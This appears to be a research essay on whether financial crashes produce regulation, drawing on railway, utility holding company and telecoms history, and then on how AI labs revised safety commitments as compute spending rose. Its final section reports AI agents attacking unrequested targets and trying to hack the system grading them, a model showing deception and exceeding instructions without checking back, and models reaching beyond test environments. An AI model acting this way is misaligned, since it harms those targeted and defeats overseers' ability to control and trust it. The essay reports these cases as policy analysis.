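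Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer who had seen a brakeman lose fingers, campaigned for years alongside the railroad unions for safer train equipment, and President Benjamin Harrison took up their cause. Many railroads objected to the cost and to government control of their equipment. Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. It required automatic couplers and power brakes on trains in interstate commerce. It also stopped railroads from defeating a lawsuit by a worker injured by an illegal car merely by arguing that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

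The panic of 1893 began about two months later. Railroads short of money said they couldn't meet the January 1898 deadline, and the commission extended it to 1900. So financial distress did weaken safety here, by postponing equipment already known to save lives.

### When the rules came

Across the five main laws, complaints about prices and losses tended to lead to rules about money, and deaths to rules about safety.

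| Law | What it regulated | Financial conditions | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1844 | Fares, cheap trains, possible state purchase | Early in a boom | Fear of monopoly |
| Britain, 1868 | Accounts | Two years after a crash | Failed and indebted railways |
| United States, 1887 | Rates and pools | Between two crashes | Shippers' complaints and a court ruling |
| Britain, 1889 | Brakes and signals | Four decades after the mania | The Armagh accident |
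| United States, 1893 | Couplers and brakes | Just before a crash | Workers' deaths and a long campaign |

The pattern has exceptions. The 1868 Act was mainly about accounts, but it also required a way for passengers on longer journeys to alert the crew, four years after a robber murdered a banker in a locked compartment. Britain began inspecting new lines in 1840, before any major disaster. Many disasters also led to no comparable law. In December 1876 an iron bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under a train and killed about 90 people, but Congress passed no law on bridges.

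The Armagh accident may have led to legislation so quickly because Parliament already knew what to require. Inspectors had recommended the same equipment for decades, and most large companies could show that it worked. Congress also knew what to require in 1893, because the industry had agreed on a coupler. Lawmakers might not have such an obvious remedy after a serious AI accident.

Crashes and financial rules are less closely linked than the table suggests. The price laws of 1844 and 1887 didn't depend on a crash, because customers resented high fares and unfair rates in good years too. Crashes also didn't reliably lead to laws. British railways defeated compulsory independent audits after 1849, and Wisconsin weakened its rate law after 1873. When a quarter of America's railroad mileage went into receivership in the 1890s, private bankers such as J. P. Morgan dealt with much of the damage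 by merging companies and replacing some of their bonds with shares. Congress didn't give the Interstate Commerce Commission control over new railroad shares and bonds until 1920.

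## Electricity holding companies, telecoms and the rules that follow a crash

Two later American booms affected the law more directly than the railway booms did. Electricity companies collapsed in the early 1930s and telecoms companies in 2001 and 2002, and both times Congress soon passed strict laws on corporate finance. Regulation of the electricity industry itself also became much tighter, but telecoms regulation became looser.

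### How stacked companies multiplied debt

In the 1920s the electricity industry needed huge sums for power stations and lines, and it raised much of the money through holding companies, which exist to own controlling shares in other companies. A holding company could borrow more cheaply than a small-town utility, replace inefficient plants with larger ones and share skilled engineers among its utilities. Nineteen holding companies controlled 90% of the local operating companies by 1930, according to *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Kent, 1993), a history from the US Energy Information Administration.

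Promoters then set up holding companies to own other holding companies. In Kent's example, each company raises half its money from bonds, a quarter from voting shares, and a quarter from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend but carry no vote.

| Company | Assets | Cost of all its voting shares |
|---|---|---|
| Three local electricity companies | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| First holding company | $7.5 million | $1.875 million |
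| Second holding company | $1.875 million | $468,750 |
| Third holding company | $468,750 | $117,188 |

A fourth holding company could therefore control $30 million of power stations and lines for about $117,000. It would gain nearly 13 times what it had paid if those assets rose in value by 5%, but would lose its whole investment if they fell by 0.4%.

The same thing happens with income. Suppose the local companies take in $3.6 million a year and spend half of it on running costs. If every bond pays 5% and every preferred share 6%, these payments use up $1.594 million of the remaining $1.8 million. The fourth company gets the last $206,000, a return of 176% a year. But if revenue drops by 6% and running costs stay the same, there is $216,000 less to pass up the pyramid. The fourth company then gets nothing, and the third can't pay its bondholders in full.

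Real pyramids usually had five or six layers and sometimes as many as twelve. Kent cites one in which the top company earned 295% while the operating companies earned an average of 5%. Holding companies also made money by selling services to the utilities they controlled. Some of their profits on these services ranged from 50% to more than 300% of the cost, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Customers paid for this through their electricity bills. State regulators could do little about it, partly because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1927 that states couldn't regulate wholesale electricity sales across their borders.

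### Samuel Insull's empire

Samuel Insull, who began his career in America as Thomas Edison's secretary, went on to run the country's best-known group of electricity companies. He sold shares and bonds to his customers and employees, and by the end his companies had about 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. Cudahy and Henderson (2005), in *From Insull to Enron*, trace his downfall mainly to his determination to keep control. When he learned in 1928 that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, was buying up shares in his companies, he protected himself by adding two more holding companies at the top of the group. In 1930 he bought Eaton out for $56 million. He had to borrow $20 million of this from New York lenders, and his only suitable collateral was shares in the two new companies.

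After the stock market crashed in October 1929, President Hoover asked business leaders to keep investing, and Insull committed his companies to another $200 million of construction. He paid for much of it with debt.

American manufacturers' revenue eventually fell by 63% in the Depression, while electricity companies' revenue fell by only 6%. The 6% fall was enough to ruin Insull, because interest and preferred dividends used up everything the operating companies could pay to the holding companies above them. Share prices fell sharply in late 1931, and his bankers took control. They brought in the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which decided that Insull had allowed too little for depreciation. Under its method, his main holding company, Middle West Utilities, had never made a profit. Middle West went into receivership in April 1932.

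Prosecutors in Chicago accused Insull of fraud and embezzlement, but he won all three trials. By 1946, when the reorganisations were complete, the public had lost $638 million, or 24% of its investment in his companies. Nearly all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts, while the operating companies kept selling electricity.

### An inquiry that began before the crash

The inquiry that led to the new law began before the crash and grew out of a campaign finance scandal. In 1926 Insull gave nearly $160,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's utilities. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him. Senators who favoured public ownership of electricity used the affair to argue that a "power trust" was corrupting elections.

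The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair business practices, reported in 1927 that it had found no conclusive evidence of such a trust. Senator Thomas Walsh demanded a new study by an independent committee, but the industry opposed this. In February 1928 the Senate compromised by giving the job back to the FTC. With new staff and a broader mandate, the commission spent seven years on the study and filled more than eighty volumes. It found, for example, that companies had overstated their assets by well over $1 billion.

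When investors began losing money, Congress already had detailed evidence of what had gone wrong. During the 1932 presidential campaign, Franklin Roosevelt attacked the "Insull monstrosity". Once in office, he set up a committee to draft legislation, and in February 1935 Senator Burton Wheeler and Congressman Sam Rayburn introduced bills to break up the holding companies. Opponents called the central provision the "death sentence".

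The industry spent millions of dollars fighting the bill. Its publicists flooded Congress with letters and pamphlets, and lobbyists warned legislators that the bill would ruin their regions' economies. The campaign included a rumour that Roosevelt had had a mental breakdown. Many small investors had reason to worry, because they owned shares in companies the government proposed to dissolve. The Senate passed the bill by 56 votes to 32, but the House of Representatives removed the "death sentence" provision.

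Senator Hugo Black then called utility executives before a committee on lobbying and demanded their correspondence. The committee learned that one executive had paid to send a congressman a thousand fake telegrams in the names of residents of a small Pennsylvania town. Investigators suspected that some protests had come from a holding company's own offices, with names copied from telephone directories. Cudahy and Henderson say Roosevelt had the votes he needed shortly afterwards. The House accepted a slightly softened death sentence clause, and Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act on 26 August 1935, less than seven months after it was introduced.

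### How much of the 1935 Act survived

The Act limited most large holding companies to a single connected electricity system and no more than two layers of holding companies. They needed the SEC's approval to issue shares or bonds, had to provide services to their utilities at cost, and couldn't borrow from them. The Act also banned holding companies from giving money to candidates or parties and made them report their lobbying.

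The companies responded with 58 lawsuits, which delayed the break-ups but did not stop them. The SEC had largely finished the break-ups by 1952. Three groups that had controlled about half of America's electricity generation became roughly 45 regional and local companies.

Breaking up the groups may have hurt outside shareholders in the subsidiaries, whom it was supposed to help. In *The Public Utility Pyramids*, Mahoney (2012) found that shares in both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries fell on news that made the Act more likely to pass. If the holding companies had simply been draining their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen. Mahoney concludes that outside shareholders benefited from their company being part of a pyramid. But the shares may also have fallen because investors feared a rushed sale of utilities or further laws against the industry, and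 share prices don't measure how the Act affected customers.

By the early 1980s the SEC was asking Congress to repeal the Act, because it thought the Act had achieved its purpose and newer rules covered the remaining risks. Congress had already weakened the Act in 1978 by exempting certain power producers, and in 1992 it exempted others instead of repealing the Act. By 1993 the holding companies under full SEC supervision owned only 19% of the assets of America's investor-owned electric utilities, while exempt holding companies owned 58%.

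The SEC also interpreted the Act leniently. In December 1993 the energy company Enron asked the SEC's staff to agree that an electricity-trading subsidiary fell outside the Act's definition of an electric utility. The staff replied eight days later that they would not recommend action against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Utility Holding Company Act*. Congress voted to repeal the Act in 2005. *PUHCA's Gone* (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006) notes that the repeal took effect in February 2006, more than 25 years after the SEC first recommended it.

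The Act remained in force for seventy years, but most of the breakups it required took place in the first seventeen. Exemptions weakened its continuing supervision long before repeal, but they could not restore the old holding companies. The effects of a rule that changes an industry's structure can therefore outlast those of a rule that depends on officials' vigilance.

### The telecoms boom

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local telephone service, then controlled by regional monopolies called the Bell companies. The Act required these companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers at regulated prices. Dozens of new companies borrowed to compete in local service, while others raced to lay fibre-optic cable between cities and under oceans. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, much as chip makers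 now invest in AI labs.

Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would increase it nearly 2,000-fold in three years. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year, which would increase it only eightfold over the same period. New equipment also let a single strand of fibre carry many signals at once, so capacity grew faster than companies laid cable.

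By 2001, less than 5% of fibre capacity was in use, by common estimates. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a cable, and it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. But several companies had often dug trenches along the same routes. Prices collapsed, and companies that had borrowed heavily couldn't pay their debts. Winstar and 360networks failed in 2001, and Global Crossing followed in January 2002.

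WorldCom, one of the largest long-distance companies, had also signed long leases on other companies' lines, and it owed the payments whether or not it had enough traffic to fill the lines. When demand fell short, its executives hid part of the cost by recording it as investment. A $100 million bill recorded as a ten-year asset, for example, reduces the first year's profit by $10 million instead of $100 million. WorldCom's internal auditors discovered the practice, and in June 2002 the company admitted to misstating $3.8 billion, a figure that eventually grew to about $11 billion. In July 2002 it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

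The surviving networks sold very cheaply. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for a controlling stake in Global Crossing, which had reported assets of $22 billion. VSNL, part of India's Tata Group, paid the conglomerate Tyco $130 million for an undersea network that had cost more than $2 billion to build. Google began acquiring unused fibre a few years after the crash. In *The World Is Flat* (2005), the journalist Thomas Friedman credited cheap fibre with making it practical for American companies to move office work to India. Cheap fibre later helped online video and cloud computing spread, although these also needed faster connections to homes and offices.

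### Stricter accounting, looser telecoms rules

Enron had gone bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. A Senate committee approved a strict bill on company accounts the following June, a week before WorldCom's admission. The full Senate passed the bill 97 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. It required chief executives to vouch personally for their companies' accounts, created a board to oversee auditors, and stopped accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audited. It also banned most company loans to executives, such as the more than $400 million WorldCom had lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers.

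The law dealt with dishonest accounts but did nothing to stop honest companies from building too much fibre. Telecoms policy, by contrast, became looser. In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, told senators that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion in market value. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the crisis might justify letting a Bell company buy WorldCom.

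The Bell companies argued that they had little reason to invest in new fibre if rivals could lease it at a regulated price. In 2003 the FCC freed them from most duties to share new fibre lines to homes. After a court struck down other sharing rules in 2004, the FCC stopped requiring them to lease rivals a complete local phone service at low regulated prices. In 2005 it ended the duty to share broadband lines, then allowed one Bell company to buy AT&T and another to buy MCI, formerly WorldCom.

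The crash was only one reason for this retreat. Courts had been rejecting the sharing rules since 1999, and Powell had favoured lighter regulation before WorldCom failed. But the bankruptcies removed many of the companies that wanted the rules and made new investment seem more urgent than competition. An industry that has just lost a lot of money can win looser regulation by persuading officials that it needs help.

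### Do crashes bring regulation?

Most major new securities laws in England and America over three hundred years came right after crashes, according to *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (Banner, 1997). Banner's explanation is that people have always distrusted speculators, but while prices are rising, too many people are making money for restrictions to be popular. When prices fall, people who defended the market turn against it.

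Banner calls this a trend, not a rule. He lists six periods between 1720 and the early 1770s when English share prices fell, and Parliament considered new regulation during or soon after most of them. But the longest fall, from 1758 to 1762, led to no such proposal. Prices were falling in about a third of the years he covers, so some of the matches could be chance. He also mostly starts from laws and looks back for a crash, so his essay can't show how often crashes lead to no new laws.

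A larger study, ECGI's *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, covers 26 countries over more than two hundred years and also finds that scandals tend to come before regulation. But in a summary published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the researchers report no evidence that the new rules reduced later misconduct. Regulation was a strong predictor of future fraud. Companies may have moved their misconduct to areas the rules didn't cover. But new rules also make more conduct count as fraud, so the finding doesn't prove that regulation made companies less honest.

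*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) examines ten financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century. Governments tended to loosen rules or supervise more lightly during the boom, then regulate heavily after the bust, sometimes so heavily that it stifled finance. This makes regulation weakest when companies are taking the most risk. In a later model, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) show how elections could cause this pattern even if some politicians know better, because competent politicians may take risks with regulation to show voters their ability.

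Dagher chose ten of the most infamous episodes, so the sample leaves out booms that ended quietly and crashes that people have forgotten. If governments loosen rules in most booms, including harmless ones, then loosening is a poor predictor of a crash. Famous crashes are also more likely to have led to famous laws. The study is better evidence of how governments behave around very large financial crises than of how likely a particular bust is to produce regulation.

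### Why reforms fade

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls what happens after a reform passes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), he explains that a crisis lets an ambitious politician defeat an industry that normally gets its way. The public then loses interest, but the industry's lobbyists stay. Officials write the detailed rules half-heartedly and enforce them weakly, and some of the rules are eventually dropped.

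Coffee traced this pattern in Sarbanes-Oxley and in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. These are only two laws from a single decade, and Dodd-Frank was less than two years old when he wrote. Coffee (2018) added evidence, reporting that American financial policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012. He saw no similar reversal in Europe, which suggests that fading depends partly on a country's politics. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) reported that enforcement of securities law in Canada rose after the 2008 crisis and later fell, as Coffee's account would predict.

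Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is more worried that bad rules will pass. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she judged four of the Act's requirements ill-conceived after comparing them with research available when Congress was voting. The Act required a company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors, for example, but none of the studies she reviewed had linked such independence to better performance. She blamed the political pressure on Congress to act quickly.

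Romano's criticism is strongest for those four requirements, but the Act also created an oversight board for auditors. Whether a company performs better is a separate question from whether its accounts are honest, though Romano considered studies of misstated accounts too. Brown replied in *Criticizing the Critics* (2006) that the Act seemed to have improved how companies were run, but conceded that nobody yet had definitive evidence on whether some provisions were worth their cost.

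A law passed in haste can also outlast one that was studied for years. In 1933 the House debated the Securities Act for only five hours before passing it. The act, which requires companies to disclose the risks of new shares and bonds, is still in force. Congress passed the holding company law after seven years of investigation and has since repealed it.

Coffee and Romano draw opposite lessons from the same politics. If the public pays attention only briefly, legislators who wait for better evidence may pass nothing, but if they act at once they may pass whatever proposal is ready. An inquiry completed before the crisis avoids much of this problem.

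### What made new rules last

Earlier regulatory work and new scandals, as well as crashes, helped bring about the 1935 Act and Sarbanes-Oxley. The FTC had been investigating the holding companies since before share prices fell, and the SEC had tried in 2000 to limit the consulting that auditors sold to the companies they audited, so legislators already had proposals to work from. In both cases, a new scandal then made a bill already in Congress hard to oppose. Black's discovery of the fake telegrams helped restore a provision that the House had removed, and WorldCom's admission came a week after the Senate committee's vote.

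Voters could also understand the wrongdoing. Most could not follow Insull's accounts, but they understood that clerks and teachers had lost their savings while he lived comfortably in Greece. WorldCom had falsely recorded bills as investments. Laying too much fibre was also costly, but it was a mistake rather than wrongdoing, so legislators had nobody to punish for it.

Finally, the opposition had lost credibility, though not necessarily money. The utilities could still afford a huge campaign in 1935, but the telegrams discredited it. The accounting firms had defeated much of the SEC's proposal in 2000. Two years later, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom, of obstructing justice, and the profession no longer had the credibility to resist. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had collapsed. Britain's railways, by contrast,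 kept enough influence after Hudson's fraud to defeat compulsory audits.

There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions matters most or whether a law needs all of them. The cases are also better evidence of how a law passes than of how well officials will enforce it twenty years later.

The rules that followed these crashes mostly protected investors and, for electricity, customers. Both groups could show how much money they had lost, and the public held more than a million shareholdings and bondholdings in Insull's companies alone. Coffee calls the prevention of wider financial crises a "political orphan", because even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry if caution would reduce lending and jobs. People who might suffer in a future accident are harder still to organise, since most of them don't know they will be affected.

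## What AI companies have done with their safety commitments as spending rose

AI companies made their first safety promises when they were spending far less on compute than they are now. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Competition, political attention and evidence of danger have also grown since then, and any of these, rather than higher spending, could explain why a company changed its promises.

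### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. It was short of chips at the time but not heavily in debt, since Microsoft had agreed that January to invest a reported $10 billion.

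The promise covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which would be 2% of the total if the company's capacity later grew tenfold. Even so, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

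This is the clearest case of a lab failing to keep a promise about compute. It resembles the choice in Gan's model, where customers and capability research compete with safety research for the same chips. Demand and rivalry mattered more here than debt, because ChatGPT's popularity made chips scarce and OpenAI wanted to keep its lead. Internal conflict may also have contributed, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier.

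### Promises that depend on rivals

By the spring of 2025, three labs had policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

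OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said the company would deploy a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to say it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

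The three companies' finances were very different. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a $100 billion profit in 2024. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and had announced two weeks earlier that it would raise up to $40 billion. Anthropic was also losing money, but less. Rivalry fits better than debt as the main reason for such clauses, because Google would have had little use for one if the reason were debt. The companies also gave rivalry as their reason, although a company that needed the money would probably say the same.

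The labs also made changes that had no obvious connection to what rivals were doing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring the defences for its riskier models to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, because few companies can defend against that threat, but Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model subject to the security requirements.

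### Late reports and a more cautious Meta

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. The company said the release was experimental. That September it extended its safety framework to cover models that might manipulate people or interfere with attempts to shut them down.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a finished one within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, days after announcing that it had raised $10 billion, half of it debt. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. xAI was therefore both more indebted and further behind on its paperwork than Google. It was also only two years old and had fewer people to write safety reports.

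In its first safety framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it couldn't reduce. For years it had let anyone download its Llama models, which allows users to remove the safeguards. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On the same day, Meta forecast capital expenditure of at least $66 billion for the year. A company spending that much has a commercial reason to stop giving its models away, so heavy investment may have encouraged a safer practice in this case.

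### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

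Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) describes the replacement as a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" that lets the company decide whether to continue. Under the current version, Anthropic still promises a delay, but only for highly capable models and only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals already have strong protections.

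Anthropic defended narrowing its safety pledge by arguing that pausing unilaterally "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised the pledge as it secured $30 billion in new funding. That counts against the idea that a cash shortage forced the change, though investors who had just put in $30 billion are unlikely to have welcomed a promise to stop training.

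Another event that week makes simple greed a poor explanation. The US defence secretary had demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. The company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. But the contract at stake was worth at most $200 million, far less than a long pause in training might have cost.

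The new policy also added some checks. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and the table of contents for version 3.0 includes rules for outside reviewers' access to them. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders still thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

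Anthropic has also been changing its policy more often. The changelog Anthropic published in July lists four versions in the policy's first 29 months, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may mean the company is learning quickly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises apply or to notice when one has been removed.

### Dangerous incidents and a White House accord

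The evidence of danger became much stronger in the summer of 2026. Amodei's September essay describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, as it became known (Hugging Face hosts AI models), did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

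Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, who check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

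Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, Amodei wrote in November. METR had already reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A lab worried about its image might have preferred to keep that private. Evaluators also make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise.

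On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

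OpenAI gave up a launch even though it needed outside money, which suggests that financial pressure does not always lead to hasty releases. Investors valuing the company at about $1.4 trillion may have feared another hacking scandal more than a late product. But OpenAI had been less careful earlier. The day after the announcement, the *New York Times* reported that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

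Altman also said OpenAI would delay listing its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". He apparently thought public shareholders could make such decisions harder. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and citing safety makes a company look better than citing most of the others.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

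- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished.

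Politics and the recent incidents can explain why all six signatories signed on the same day. Their finances can't, because the group ranged from Nvidia, which sells chips, to labs that spend outside funding on them. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments, and a voluntary accord was an easy way to respond while the president opposed new rules. The companies gave up little by signing, because the accord requires outside evaluators but not the employee-like access that Anthropic had already promised.

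### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

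Rojas (2026) lists several other steps in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. It had moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It would also try out its 14-day waiting period.

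Holding back a release can lose Anthropic sales immediately, because the company has already paid to train the model. The transfer of staff may hurt the company more in the long run, since it takes experienced people away from the teams that keep Anthropic competitive. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, cited the transfer as evidence that the company was doing more than delaying a single run.

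The pretraining delay itself seems to gain very little time, a median of two to three days by the AI Futures Project's estimate, because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei appears to think American companies and lawmakers can do this largely by themselves. Lifland did see some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

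The delay also showed more restraint than the October prospectus suggested, since Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The two may conflict less than they seem to, because a prospectus is likely to describe the least restraint a company will show. Anthropic may also think it can delay for six weeks without an agreement, but not for a year.

Amodei said that no security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic's November delay. But the METR findings had come out early that month and confirmed the acceleration that had worried him in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports rumours that the company had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims overblown.

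Anthropic may have lost less ground to competitors by waiting because OpenAI had recently cancelled a model. Dearnaley argued that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn as Anthropic was now giving up, and that Chinese labs were falling behind because they could no longer copy American models so easily. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that its leaders reasoned this way, but the timing is consistent with it.

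Politics could have mattered too. A more suspicious commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the delay would end at about the time a new Congress took office, and Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Amodei also proposed legislation in the same essay, and a company's call for limits on AI development is more convincing if it has just slowed its own work.

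Anthropic was also losing the support of people who cared about safety. Several prominent researchers had broken with it, Nolan reports, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares were listed. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic recruits on its reputation for safety, so it had good reason to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't easily see occasionally force its decisions.

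### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Investors had many reasons to buy besides caution, so the rise doesn't show that they reward it.

The shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), so about two-fifths of the roughly 29% gain over the two days came before the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, rose 1.45% on the day of the announcement. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), didn't mention the delay. It linked the rise to rumours of strong November sales and to an analyst's forecast that Anthropic's annualised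 revenue would grow about 10% in the month, from $81 billion.

If the delay had reduced the company's value by 2%, nobody could have detected the loss among such large movements. The share price can show at most that investors didn't panic. That is still some evidence against the view that public shareholders will punish any delay, since a newly listed company announced one and its shares ended the day higher.

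### Do labs with weaker finances get worse safety grades?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. The grades in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* can be compared with how each company was paying for compute at the time.

| Company | Safety grade | Main source of money for compute, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
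| Anthropic | C+ | Investors; had just promised Microsoft $30 billion |
| OpenAI | C+ | Investors; had announced about $1.4 trillion of commitments |
| Google DeepMind | C | Alphabet's profits |
| xAI | D | Investors, and loans secured on chips |
| Meta | D | Its own profits, plus a $30 billion bond sale |

The companies with the heaviest obligations relative to their cash did not get the worst grades. OpenAI, which had announced commitments worth many times its revenue, came second of the five, while Meta, which was very profitable, came last. xAI had loans and a low grade, which fits the idea that debt harms safety, but debt does not explain Meta's equally low grade.

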